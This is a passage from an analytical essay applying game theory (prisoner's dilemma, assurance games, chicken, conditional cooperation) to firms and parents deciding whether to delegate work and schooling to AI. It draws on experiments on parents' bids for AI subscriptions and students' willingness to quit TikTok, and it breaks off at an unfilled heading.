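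Banerjee and Wang propose a transfer between firms as a remedy. Automated firms pay into a pool and firms with teams draw from it, so it costs the public nothing. They would set the transfer equal to the income that one more team creates for everyone else, between 14 and 20 a year in the example. A much smaller transfer could start a recovery if rebuilding teams were free and firms looked only at current profits. With 80 percent of firms automated, a firm with a team earns 1.56 less than an automated one. The gap would close if each automated firm paid 0.31 and each firm with a team received 1.25. That support could end once more than 47 percent of firms had teams.

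Governments already run schemes of this type for electric cars. Under China's rules, carmakers that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more, and these purchases totaled 10.9 billion yuan in 2021.

The tax in the layoff model has to be permanent, but in the assurance range the transfer can be withdrawn once the industry has recovered, because firms then prefer to keep their teams without it. If AI improves enough to make automating the dominant strategy, the charge must stay in force, even if every firm keeps its team and nobody pays it. Banerjee and Wang find that when rebuilding is expensive, it can be best to preserve the remaining teams without restoring any, and when very few remain, it can be best to let the industry automate fully. From some starting points, expectations of either recovery or further automation would be self-fulfilling even with the transfer,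 so the authorities would have to persuade firms which way the industry was heading. As with the tax, they would also have to be able to tell which firms really had a team.

### How competence could sustain itself

The complementarity in this model comes from wages. The model assumes that a firm that wants its specialists back can always find some to hire and someone to train them. If competence is easier to keep when other firms keep it too, the case for an assurance game is stronger than in the model. Suppose that good recruits, capable colleagues and demanding clients make a team worth 10 more a year when every firm has one than when no firm does. The assurance range in the example then widens from 49–51 cents to 49–54 cents and includes cases that were prisoner's dilemmas.

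Cooper and John describe an economy in which people produce goods only if they expect to find someone to trade with, so production is worthwhile when many others produce. Training could work the same way. People train as auditors if enough firms will employ them, and firms can keep audit posts filled if enough people train. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* models a similar link. Novices accept low wages to learn from a skilled expert, partly because they expect to have novices of their own one day who will do the same. In this model, training is therefore worth more now if it will continue later, but that complementarity alone doesn't establish two stable outcomes.

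The supply of recruits also gives a firm a reason to stop training and hire people whom others have trained, which works best when all the others keep training. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) leaves open whether firms will redesign their career ladders or take on fewer juniors and hope to find senior judgment elsewhere. It sketches one redesign for call centers, in which new agents practice on AI output instead of raw customer calls, and advance through handling difficult cases and evaluating quality to supervising operations.

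AI also makes training juniors a greater burden for a firm. According to *The Capability Transfer*, once AI covers the routine core of a job, only the hardest work still turns a junior into an expert. The firm has to give juniors that work without help, make them answerable for it and accept visibly worse results. If clients compare firms with one another, worse results would hurt a firm less when its rivals' juniors were also learning on hard cases. This last point is conjecture, but if it holds, firms would have a reason to train juniors only if others did.

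**Colleagues who can review work.** In another of Cooper and John's examples, output depends on whoever makes the least effort, so nobody gains by doing more than the rest. Checking AI's work may sometimes follow this pattern. An auditor who finds an error needs somebody at the client who understands the objection and can correct the accounts. If the client has delegated its bookkeeping to AI and nobody there can follow the objection, the auditor's skill is worth less. Applying the example to AI oversight is conjecture, and it fails wherever one good checker at the end of the chain can catch everything, because competent people at earlier stages then make that checker less necessary.

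**Professional standards.** *The partial adoption trap* (2026) models peer pressure among doctors choosing whether to adopt health AI genuinely or only in part. Genuine adopters benefit from having colleagues who do the same, and doctors in either group face a penalty where the other choice is the custom. This pressure reinforces both stable outcomes, and when the penalty for defying a culture of partial adoption is high, fewer starting points lead back to genuine adoption. The pressure disappears for AI that works as a point solution and matters most for AI that changes the whole system of care. Extending the result to staffing is conjecture, but if it holds, a profession's norms would help preserve human checking while most members practiced it and speed its disappearance once most had stopped.

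In Banerjee and Wang's model, clients pay more for a team's work. The paper cites a field experiment on investment advice in which keeping a human specialist involved made clients rely on the advice more. But the size of this premium in the model doesn't depend on how many firms have teams. Clients would create an assurance game directly only if they demanded human checking more strongly when it was common, perhaps because they had learned to recognize it or saw its absence as a warning. That is conjecture too, and scarcity could have the opposite effect, since the few firms still offering human checking might be able to charge more if it became rare.

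Small groups have the simplest route to a mutually supporting norm. In Hila's coordination game over disclosure and record-keeping, two people each get A if both follow a strict norm and B if both follow a lax one that prioritizes speed. If they differ, the strict person gets C and the lax one D. Hila assumes that A is greater than both B and D, and that B is greater than C, which makes this an assurance game. These assumptions don't determine which norm is risk-dominant, meaning the better choice for someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to follow either norm. The strict norm is risk-dominant only if A + C is greater than B + D, so a group whose strict members lose a lot of time to a lax colleague may still settle on the lax norm.

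Hila argues that openly discussing what use is acceptable creates obligations among participants, but also notes that people may say they don't use AI merely to save face. If a member can use AI without recording it and still enjoy the group's reputation for care, D may exceed A for that person, in which case the game is no longer one of assurance.

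## How the same delegation can be either game, or neither

In the examples of the two audit firms and the local service firms, changing a single number turned one game into the other. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, gives a simpler example, in which two men are rowing home across a lake to a hot dinner. If they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, either man will row even if the other doesn't, so there is no problem to solve. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone turns the boat in circles, so each wants to row only if the other does, which makes this a stag hunt. The dilemma and assurance readings of AI delegation could likewise both be right, under different conditions.

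### Firms that meet again

Two audit firms that meet every year can escape their prisoner's dilemma by threatening to retaliate, but only if they trust each other enough to start by cooperating. Skyrms traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who imagined a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that nobody would accept the Foole as a partner again, except by mistake.

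Let d be the probability, at the end of each year, that the two firms will face the same choice the next year. Suppose each firm can either keep until the other delegates and then delegate for good, or delegate from the start. If both plan to keep, each expects a total of 4/(1 − d). If only one delegates from the start, it gets 5 in the first year and 2 a year after that, for an expected total of 5 + 2d/(1 − d). Planning to keep is therefore at least as good a reply to a rival with the same plan when d is at least one-third, which matches Dasdan's condition when cheaters are always caught. Delegating from the start is still the best reply to a rival that does the same, because a firm that waits gets 0 in the first year instead of 2. Above one-third, the dilemma therefore becomes an assurance game.

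A firm still needs some confidence that its rival will keep. At d = 0.5, mutual keeping is worth 8 to the firm, delegating while its rival keeps is worth 7, keeping while its rival delegates is worth 2, and mutual delegation is worth 4. Keeping is the better choice only if the firm is more than two-thirds sure that its rival plans to keep. At d = 0.75, the four values are 16, 11, 6 and 8, and the threshold drops to two-sevenths. In general, the threshold is 2(1 − d)/(1 + d), which falls below one-half when d passes 0.6, so keeping is risk-dominant above that point. Skyrms works through a similar example in which a cautious player would still defect. He concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma into the problem of cooperation in the stag hunt, rather than solving it.

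*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. Most of the games were repeated and ended at random. The paper estimates how a player's opening move depends on the payoffs, on d and on experience. Putting the audit payoffs into its equations gives the last two columns below. A "game" here is a whole series of rounds with one partner.

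| Chance of another round (d) | Confidence needed for keeping to pay | Players who open by cooperating, first game | Players who open by cooperating, fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeping never pays | 44% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 29% | 57% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 60% | 76% |

Experienced players respond strongly to d, but beginners hardly do. At d = 0.5 mutual keeping is an equilibrium, yet fewer than half of experienced players would open by keeping. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is a good choice even for someone with serious doubts about the other player. Firms deciding whether to let go of their last human checkers have never made that choice before, so they may behave more like players in their first game. They would then be more trusting than the theory implies when d is low, and less trusting when it is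 high.

The calculation assumes that each firm sees at the end of the year what the other has done. If a firm takes k years to notice that its rival has stopped training people, the formulas hold with d^k in place of d. With d = 0.9 and a five-year delay, the confidence a firm needs rises from 11 to 51 percent, and a firm that trusts the wrong rival loses 2 a year for five years. Which game the firms are in therefore depends heavily on how well outsiders can observe AI use.

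The firms' expectations about AI matter too, because d includes the chance that the choice will still exist next year. A firm that expects human checkers to be useless in two years has little future cooperation to lose.

In the forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Demski (2020) makes the general case that repetition, reputation, enforceable contracts and insight into how others think turn most apparent prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts. One reviewer objected that human games always end. If players know the last possible round, they will defect in it regardless of what came before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before that, and so on back to the first. Another commenter replied that cooperation can still be an equilibrium if the number of rounds is finite but unknown, and the reviewer accepted the correction. A publicly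 known end date for human auditing would therefore do more harm than a vague expectation that auditing will end someday.

Repetition helps less in a large industry partly because a firm that delegates to punish one defector also hurts every firm that has not delegated. Wolitzky (2022) surveys models of large populations in *Cooperation in Large Societies* and emphasizes that cooperation depends on who interacts with whom, what they know about one another, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

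### Conditional cooperators and the people who delegate anyway

Even in a game played once, people may care about more than their own payoff. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 Zurich students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A token paid into a joint project returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so it cost its owner 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. A student who cared only about money would pay in nothing. Each student stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. They played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

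Half of the 44 students were *conditional cooperators*, people who do their part if they expect enough others to do theirs, and they gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen students (about 30 percent) gave nothing whatever the others did. Another six matched the others up to about ten tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The monetary payoffs were a prisoner's dilemma for every student, but judging by their own tables, many of the conditional cooperators would have treated the game more like an assurance game.

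A few free riders can undo cooperation in such a group. Say a group has three people who each contribute the average of what the other members gave in the previous round, and a fourth who never contributes. If the three start at 20 tokens, they give 13.3 in the next round, then 8.9, and less than 3 after five rounds, though none of them wanted this outcome. The Zurich students' contributions would have fallen faster, because most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this is why contributions usually fall when such games are repeated.

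When each party must either keep or delegate, the outcome depends on how many delegators each will tolerate. In a group of ten firms, suppose one delegates whatever happens. A second keeps only if nobody else delegates, a third tolerates one delegator, a fourth tolerates two, and so on up to the tenth, which tolerates eight. The first firm's choice leads the second to delegate, their choices lead the third to do so, and eventually all ten delegate. If the third firm had tolerated two delegators instead of one, eight firms would have kept. Two industries with almost identical attitudes can therefore end up with very different numbers of delegators, and the outcome reveals little about what the typical firm wanted. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, lists communication, punishment and letting cooperators find each other as possible remedies for this fragility.

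The Zurich proportions have held up well. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications, with more than 7,000 observations in total. They found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and people who contribute substantially whatever others do were very rare.

The same person can be a conditional cooperator in one game and a free rider in another. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022), 138 online workers and 152 students played eight prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. In each game, they stated how they would respond to a partner who had already cooperated or defected. The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27 to 48 percent depending on the game, and more than 70 percent of participants changed their strategy at least once. They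 were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them little and greatly reduce their partner's payoff.

If this carries over to AI, better AI could weaken cooperation both by raising what a firm or worker gains from delegating and by reducing the number of people willing to forgo that gain for the sake of others. But the evidence comes from individuals playing for small sums, and a manager who gives up profits on principle may have to answer to owners who don't share that principle. Finding out how many people would hold back from using AI if others did requires measuring demand for it directly.

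How many conditional cooperators are enough? Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, derive a threshold for strangers who meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Selfish players care only about the material payoffs. Conditional cooperators also get a benefit b from mutual cooperation, large enough that R + b exceeds T. Nobody can tell which type the other player is. Without AI, cooperation is possible only if the share of conditional cooperators is at least

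κ = (P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S).

With the audit payoffs and b = 2, the threshold is two-thirds. Below it everyone defects, including the many who would have cooperated, and an observer could easily mistake them all for selfish. A population that is half conditional cooperators, like the Zurich students, would need b to be at least 3 to reach the threshold. Even above the threshold, universal defection remains an equilibrium.

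Ao and Wu then let players act through AI agents. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, an unconstrained AI leaves its user free to defect, and each player can see which one the other has chosen. Because the commitment is visible, cooperation is possible with fewer conditional cooperators. If conditional cooperators make up half the population in the audit example, half of them adopt the moral AI, and the other half cooperate when they meet it. Selfish players exploit it when they meet it, so they average 2.75 while conditional cooperators average 2.25. Everyone would otherwise have received 2. If more profitable preferences spread over time, the share of conditional cooperators shrinks to one-third, at which point nobody uses the moral AI any more.

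Ao and Wu note that the logic applies to any visible device that binds its user but not the other party. A firm's public commitment to keep its human checkers could be one. Such a commitment might persuade like-minded firms to keep theirs, but also give an advantage to firms that make no promise. Letting players refuse a partner can prevent that advantage. In one resulting equilibrium, even selfish players adopt the moral AI because nobody will deal with them otherwise, and everyone gets the full reward of 4. Other equilibria still favor the selfish, so the right to refuse helps only if players use it against those who don't adopt the moral AI.

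### When others' keeping is a reason to delegate

A firm can also have a reason to delegate when its rivals are competent, because it can stop training its own staff and hire people other firms have trained. If nearly all firms have let their experts go, the few that still have them can charge high fees to rescue clients whose AI audits have failed.

In the audit example, suppose such fees raise the payoff from keeping alone (S) from 0 to 3, while T, R and P stay at 5, 4 and 2. A firm now does better to delegate if its rival keeps (5 against 4) and to keep if its rival delegates (3 against 2). Game theorists call this *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers race toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In a large industry with these payoffs, the net gain from delegating is g(x) = 1 − 2x, which is positive when few others delegate and negative when many do. The industry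 therefore settles with half of its firms keeping. The average payoff is then 3.5, which is less than the 4 firms would get if all kept but much better than the 2 they would get if all delegated.

In a game of chicken, reassurance backfires. If other firms credibly promise to keep their people, delegating becomes more attractive to a firm because those firms' experts will be available when it needs them. Publicizing how many firms still train auditors could therefore persuade some of them to stop training them.

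A related game, the *volunteer's dilemma*, applies when one competent party is enough for everybody. Suppose each firm gains 10 if at least one firm can still audit without AI, and keeping this ability costs 2. Each firm would rather another firm kept it. If the firms choose independently and all have the same probability of keeping it, each is indifferent between keeping it and delegating when there is a one in five chance that all the others delegate. The chance that nobody keeps the ability then rises with the number of firms. With two firms, each keeps it 80 percent of the time, and there is a 4 percent chance that neither does. With ten firms, each keeps it only about 16 percent of the time, and the chance that none does is 17 percent.

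The cheapest remedy here is to choose someone and pay them to keep the skills. A profession could fund a reserve of auditors at one firm or public body and leave everyone else free to delegate. This works for skills that people can take to another employer in time to help, but not for knowledge of a firm's own systems and clients, or for checks that must happen every day inside every firm.

### Agreeing to keep but not on how

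Firms may all be willing to keep human reviewers and still disagree about what that requires. A large audit firm might prefer a rule that every firm employ at least fifty certified reviewers, which would cost it little but burden a small competitor heavily. The small firm would prefer a fixed ratio of reviewers to clients. Both might prefer either rule to universal delegation, and might obey whichever one was in force.

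Demski argues that most real-life stag hunts also have several stags, and the hunters disagree about which to pursue. He illustrates this with two friends who want to meet at a pub. Alice prefers one pub and Bob another, but each cares far more about being together. If both go to Alice's favorite, she gets 20 and Bob gets 10, and at Bob's favorite the numbers are reversed. If each goes to their own favorite, they get 2 apiece. Demski calls this a Schelling problem, since the friends need a *focal point*, an outcome they will converge on because it stands out to both of them.

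Repetition makes such disputes more likely because it makes many different agreements self-enforcing. With the original dilemma payoffs, one patient audit firm could announce that it will keep in only two years out of three, and will delegate forever unless its rival keeps every year. The rival would average 2.67, still more than the 2 it would get from permanent delegation, while the demanding firm would average 4.33. But the rival can make the same threat in reverse. If both carry out their threats, they end up with 2 each, although neither wanted universal delegation.

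The parties then have to agree on a rule before assurances that others will comply, or penalties for those who don't, are of much use. Demski thinks most collective action problems are bargaining problems for this reason, and that social norms or the state can usually enforce an agreement once there is one. He also warns that a group that has finally adopted one solution tends to oppose every alternative, which prevents later improvements.

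His "most" is a judgment. One reviewer checked it against five standard examples of the prisoner's dilemma and thought climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race fit the bargaining model well. Advertising did not, because competition rules limit what rival companies may say to each other. Doping in sport was mixed, because each athlete faces a dilemma that only testing and bans can control, while the sports bodies that write the rules have to bargain over issues like medical exemptions. AI delegation could easily be mixed in the same way, with firms bargaining over a staffing standard that each would break if nobody checked. Audit firms that tried to agree on staffing among themselves might also run into the legal limits that apply to advertisers.

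### When delegating is good for everyone

When AI is simply a better way to do the work, there is no conflict, but people may still delegate too little. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this from a negotiation experiment.

In one experiment, 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each group had one kind of AI help per game, and all three kinds used the same model. An Advisor recommended moves, a Coach commented on a player's own plan, and a Delegate made the move itself, which the player could not veto. Players could take any turn without the AI.

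When participants were asked which they would want in future, 44 percent chose the Advisor, 21 percent chose no AI, and 19 percent chose the Delegate. Yet only access to the Delegate appeared to help the groups. Groups without AI had captured about 54 percent of the possible gains from trade in an earlier experiment, and access to the Delegate added about 8 percentage points. The evidence for this benefit is only suggestive, because the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.10 after correction for the number of comparisons.

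Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how people used the AI's advice. Players with an Advisor often ignored its proposals or made them more cautious, and players with a Coach seldom changed their plans. Time pressure may also have contributed, because the AI needed about ten seconds of each 60-second turn. This left players less time to consider advice but did not hinder the Delegate.

Players who never used the Delegate to make an offer did at least as well as those who did, averaging 0.218 on the study's scale against 0.201. If the Delegate's offers improved the market for everybody, delegating contributed to the common good and refusing was free riding. That would reverse the roles of keeping and delegating in the audit dilemma. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the better negotiators may have chosen to play for themselves. They also estimate that delegating probably benefited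 the people who did it. If so, the others held back because they wanted to stay in control, and there was no material dilemma.

The experiment took about an hour, and a player who used the Delegate in one game could still bargain unaided in the next. It therefore covers the handing over of decisions, but not the gradual loss of skill that is a drawback of delegation for audit firms. Delegating the same task could be free of conflict at first and become a dilemma over a decade, once the people who used to do it have forgotten how.

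## What parents and students would do if others held back

To tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, we need to know what people would choose if few others delegated. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) came close to asking parents this in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*. They measured how much parents would pay for AI that their teenagers could use for schoolwork, depending on how many other teenagers used it. Delegating here means giving a child AI that will produce the answers, which puts the child's own skills at risk, and keeping means having the child do the work without it.

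### Bids for an AI subscription

In the main experiment, 993 American parents of 13- to 18-year-olds bid for a $60, three-month subscription to the AI service Claude Pro. Each parent made four bids, for cases where 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers then picked one parent in a hundred and drew a random sum of money. If the parent had bid more than that sum, they got the subscription. Otherwise, they got the money. Under this rule, parents did best by bidding exactly what the subscription was worth to them, because their bid determined whether they won it but not how much money they gave up for it. Only half of the parents who tried a test question about the rule got it right, and the rest had to leave the study.

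Bids rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI. Parents in the control group bid an average of $22.88 across the four cases. Together, these figures imply bids of about $17 when 20 percent of other teenagers use AI and $28 when 80 percent do.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, give the same main figures but report eight experiments instead of four. In one of the new experiments, 186 parents each saw only one case, so they could not raise a bid just because they thought they should bid more at a higher percentage. They bid $17.98 on average at 20 percent and $26.02 at 80 percent, a somewhat smaller rise.

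The bids for low peer use matter most for telling the two games apart, but they were the least likely to count for real money. Of each parent's four bids, the researchers used the one whose assumed level of peer use was closest to actual AI use in the parent's region. More than 70 percent of teenagers used AI in every observed region except South Dakota, so the 80 percent bid nearly always counted. Parents did not know this and thought each case fairly likely, but those who guessed that AI use was common had less reason to think hard about the 20 percent bid.

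Peer use could also raise bids without any pressure to keep up, if parents take other families' choices as a sign that AI is good for learning. Two smaller experiments tested this. In the third experiment, 200 parents imagined that either 20 or 80 percent of teenagers used AI. In the fourth, 674 American parents read that, according to an earlier survey, about 40 or 80 percent of teenagers in their state did. If parents were learning from others, those given the higher figure should have been less willing to ban AI from education, but Bursztyn and colleagues found no significant difference in either experiment. In the fourth, the higher figure also did not significantly change how parents rated Claude Pro's quality or the importance of AI literacy. The third experiment was too small to rule out a ten-point drop in support for a ban, and the fourth only barely rules it out. Still, learning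 from others is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 60 percent in bids.

### What a warning changed

All parents in the main experiment read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they are using it. About half also read a warning that high school students with access to GPT later scored nearly 20 percent lower in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. Before the warning, parents on average expected AI to improve such skills, but those who read it came to expect AI to damage them.

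The warning lowered bids by only 36 cents on average, which could easily be due to chance. But it raised the share of parents who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, from 44 percent in the control group to 57 percent among those who read the warning. Many parents therefore wanted AI for their own child while preferring that no student have it. These preferences fit either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game once most other families have delegated.

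The finding that a warning doesn't change demand is less firm than the headline suggests. The second experiment, with 999 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada, was nearly the same but left out the sentence about AI's benefits. There the warning cut the average bid by $4.22, or nearly a fifth. It also reduced how much bids rose with each ten-point increase in peer use, from $2.09 to $1.41, or about a third. In one of the experiments added in 2026, a stronger warning, based on a report that reviewed many studies, also lowered bids. Warnings can therefore reduce demand, although bids still rose with peer use after every warning.

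### The same bids at different prices

The net gain from delegating, g(x), is a parent's bid minus the price of the subscription, in dollars. If the straight line through the average bids continues beyond the cases that parents saw, the subscription is worth about $14 when no other teenagers use AI and $32 when all of them do. Which game parents are in then depends on the price.

| Price of three months | Net gain if no others use AI | Net gain if all others do | Situation of the average parent |
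|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $14 | $32 | Buying is dominant, as in a prisoner's dilemma |
| $20 | −$6 | $12 | Assurance game, switching point about 34% |
| $30 | −$16 | $2 | Assurance game, switching point about 89% |
| $60 | −$46 | −$28 | Not buying is dominant |

Bursztyn and colleagues did not make this calculation. It is an extrapolation, because they never asked parents about 0 percent. The experiment in which each parent saw one case gives similar results, with a value of about $15 at 0 percent and a switching point of 35 percent at a price of $20.

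On these figures, with more than 70 percent of teenagers using AI, a parent would have to be convinced that the true share was, or soon would be, about half that before turning down a $20 subscription. A parent who expected half of other teenagers to use AI would value the subscription at about $23, and would still buy it at $20 but not at $30. Raising the price by $10 might therefore reduce subscriptions more than a campaign of promises to hold back, but it would do little about free AI, which most of these families already had.

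The free version is also the main reason to be cautious about the first row of the table. Parents were bidding for a premium plan that allows much more use, so their bids show how much they valued additional AI use rather than having any access at all. About 94 percent of the teenagers in the main experiment already used AI at least occasionally, so a parent who would pay nothing for the premium plan was not necessarily keeping a child's schoolwork free of AI.

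Averages can also hide differences among parents, since an average of $14 could mean that every parent would pay $14 or that 35 percent would pay $40 and the rest nothing. A parent who would pay to keep AI away from a child can't express that in a bid, because the lowest sensible bid is zero. The average bid will therefore be positive if even a few parents want the subscription, which makes a dilemma over free AI look more common than it may be.

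### Parents who are in neither game

Both games also require that a parent would prefer everyone to hold back from delegating to AI. In the main experiment, 56 percent of the control group and 43 percent of the parents who had read the warning did not want a ban, so neither game describes them. Some of them might favor milder limits, but the question offered only a complete ban.

Support for a ban depends on the kind of AI. In another experiment added in 2026, 202 parents considered Khanmigo, a structured tutoring system, and Photomath, which solves math problems for the student. Their bids for both products rose about equally steeply with peer use, but 39 percent would ban tools like Khanmigo and 56 percent tools like Photomath. So demand that rises with peer use is not evidence that people regret the result.

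Of the 993 parents in the main experiment, 458 wanted no student to use AI but had a teenager who used it. When the researchers asked these parents why, the most common type of answer, given by about 20 percent, was that AI is everywhere and a child without it would fall behind. Roughly 13 percent said their child used it only outside schoolwork, another 13 percent allowed it only within limits, and 11 percent said they could not control it. Bursztyn and colleagues treat the 20 percent as a minimum, since people often leave things out of short written answers. But a parent who can't control a teenager's AI use isn't choosing between keeping and delegating, and a promise from other parents would not change that.

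### What parents say about a class without AI

At the end of the third experiment, the researchers asked parents how likely they would be to let their child use AI if no classmates did. A majority would not, and a majority also thought that a child without AI would be at a disadvantage compared with classmates. These answers suggest an assurance game, while the extrapolated bids suggest a prisoner's dilemma for any AI that is free.

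The two results could both hold if a minority of parents want AI badly enough to keep the average bid well above zero. The comparisons also differ, because a child who is the only AI user in a class of thirty may look like a cheat, while a child in a state where few teenagers use AI may have several classmates who do. The question about the class is closer to what a school would have to know, but it is weaker evidence because it was hypothetical and went to only 200 parents, all of whom had just read the warning. Holding a child back in such a class also sounds virtuous and is easy to promise. The answer doesn't show a parent's motive either. The parent could be a conditional cooperator or could simply believe that the child no longer needs AI to keep up.

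Bursztyn and colleagues write that the parents' situation "resembles a prisoner's dilemma". They explain that each parent has an incentive to allow AI if others will do the same, but this is also true in an assurance game. In the 2026 version, they write that "each parent's optimal choice depends on what others do". If that is literally true, no choice is dominant and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

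Their formal model does not settle the question either. In the model, parents care about their child's current performance, which suffers when others use AI and the child does not, and about the child's later skills, which AI erodes. Bursztyn and colleagues define a parent as in a "rat race" if the parent buys AI at the current level of use but would prefer that AI did not exist. Neither condition concerns what the parent would do if nobody else used AI.

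Suppose AI is free and a child who is the only one using it gains 10 in class standing. If everyone uses it, nobody's standing changes, but if only one child goes without, that child loses 30. If the effects grow steadily with use, AI improves a child's standing by 10 + 20x compared with going without, where x is the share of other children who use it. A parent who puts the later harm at 8 sees a net gain of 2 + 20x, which is always positive, so this parent is in a prisoner's dilemma. A parent who puts the harm at 15 sees a net gain of −5 + 20x, which turns positive when x passes 25 percent, so this parent is in an assurance game with that switching point. When 80 percent of children use AI, both parents allow it but wish it did not exist, so both are in a rat race. Reassurance that others will hold back could help only the more worried parent.

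This suggests that a convincing warning could turn a dilemma into an assurance game without reducing AI use at first. The bids so far don't show this effect. In the second experiment, where the warning did lower demand, it reduced the straight line's predicted value at zero peer use by less than a dollar.

The lack of an effect in the main experiment doesn't confirm the model either. In the model, a warning makes AI look worse for a parent's own child, but it also implies that other children's skills are declining. The model assumes that skills are worth more among skilled people, so the parent has less reason to protect the child's skills if everyone else's are declining. These effects oppose each other, so demand for AI could rise, fall or stay the same.

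### Students who would pay to shut down TikTok

An overlapping group of researchers had already run a more complete test with social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students in 2023 how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The average TikTok user wanted $55 if everyone else carried on as usual, and $39 if other participating students at the same university were also offered money to quit. The average user was willing to pay $24 to have all participating students, themselves included, quit together.

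Unlike the AI bids, these answers let us work out all four payoffs of the game for the average user. The table sets the payoff at zero for the present situation, in which everyone uses the app. The third column covers map apps, which the researchers included for comparison because few people feel left out without one.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others quit, the user stays (T) | $63 | $43 | $25 |
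| Everyone quits (R) | $24 | $6 | −$17 |
| Nobody quits (P) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only the user quits (S) | −$55 | −$47 | −$49 |

The payoffs for TikTok and Instagram are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. The average user would like everyone to quit, but would prefer to stay on after everyone else had quit. Map apps don't have this problem, because users are better off when everyone has them. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a way to coordinate might not be enough to get social media users to quit, since using the apps may be a dominant strategy.

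Individual students differ, however. About 92 percent of TikTok users wanted to be paid to quit if others stayed, and 72 percent still did if others had been asked to quit too. For Instagram, the share fell from 86 to 69 percent. So roughly one user in five would stop demanding money once others had been asked to quit. Users in this group who would also like everyone to quit are in an assurance game, but most users are not.

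The true share could be larger. The second question was about students who had been *asked* to quit. Some of them would presumably have refused, and friends elsewhere would have carried on. Users' answers to it also tended to stay close to the first sum the researchers offered. When Bursztyn and colleagues corrected for this among the TikTok users they could test, the average payment fell from $50 to $32, and the share who needed no payment rose from 9 to 24 percent.

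Other weaknesses could bias the results in the opposite direction. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. The mass shutdown also never happened, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. On average, participants in the Instagram survey had put the chance that enough students would sign up at about 45 percent.

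A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the trap with an imaginary person who is happiest when social media doesn't exist and joins only once a critical mass of others has. That person is in an assurance game and would leave again if enough others left. The average TikTok user in the experiment, who still wanted $39 to leave in the smaller network, is not much like this person. The brief recommends regulating the features that make people feel left out when they don't use a platform. That could help in either game, because people would lose less by quitting alone, but a user whose dominant strategy is to stay would do so unless quitting alone became better than staying.

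The researchers also asked students to rank three outcomes, in which everyone quits, only they quit, or nobody quits. Among TikTok users, 40 percent ranked everyone quitting first, while 33 percent ranked being the only one to quit first. The second group could already quit on their own, so habit or lack of self-control may explain their use better than either game. The researchers did not include the outcome that separates the two games, in which everyone else quits and the student stays.

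The TikTok results apply only imperfectly to AI in schools. A person who uses TikTok when few others do has fewer friends to interact with, whereas a student who uses AI when few classmates do may gain more in class standing than if many used it. However, a parent who lets a child use AI accepts a loss of skill that may outlast any gain in grades. The social media results show how to identify a dilemma, but they cannot establish that parents are in one.

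### An experiment that would tell the games apart

Researchers could find out which game a particular group of parents is in by offering them a class where other students hold back. They would recruit whole classes for a term in which students do their schoolwork without AI, and ask each parent how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for their child's class to take part. They would then offer a few randomly chosen families an exemption that let only their child use AI. Parents could bid for the exemption, or bid to keep their child under the rule. Among parents who wanted the rule for the class, those who would pay for an exemption would be in a prisoner's dilemma, while those who would turn down a free one, but would let their child use AI if most of the class did, would be in an assurance game.

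The experiment would have to cover free AI as well as premium plans, and the researchers would have to enforce the rule for everyone else. Otherwise, a parent might want the exemption only because other families seemed likely to cheat. Some exemptions should be public and others private, since students can easily hide AI use and some parents may refuse an exemption only because others would disapprove. Teenagers should also make their own bids, because many parents say they don't control what their children do.

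Repeating the offer with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the class exempt would show the share at which each parent would switch. The spread of these switching points matters as much as their average, because a few families who would use AI regardless of what others did could set off a cascade like the one among the ten firms.

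## What firms would do if their competitors kept people

Researchers have asked parents what they would do at different levels of AI use, but apparently nobody has asked firms whether they would let their human reviewers go if all their competitors kept theirs. A firm that delegated alone would save salaries and the cost of getting people to check AI carefully, but it would lose any premium clients pay for human work. If the savings are greater than the loss, and firms would still rather all keep their reviewers than all let them go, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. There is some evidence on each of these amounts and on how firms react to one another, though much of it concerns buying AI, which a firm can do without dismissing anyone.

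### What chief executives say

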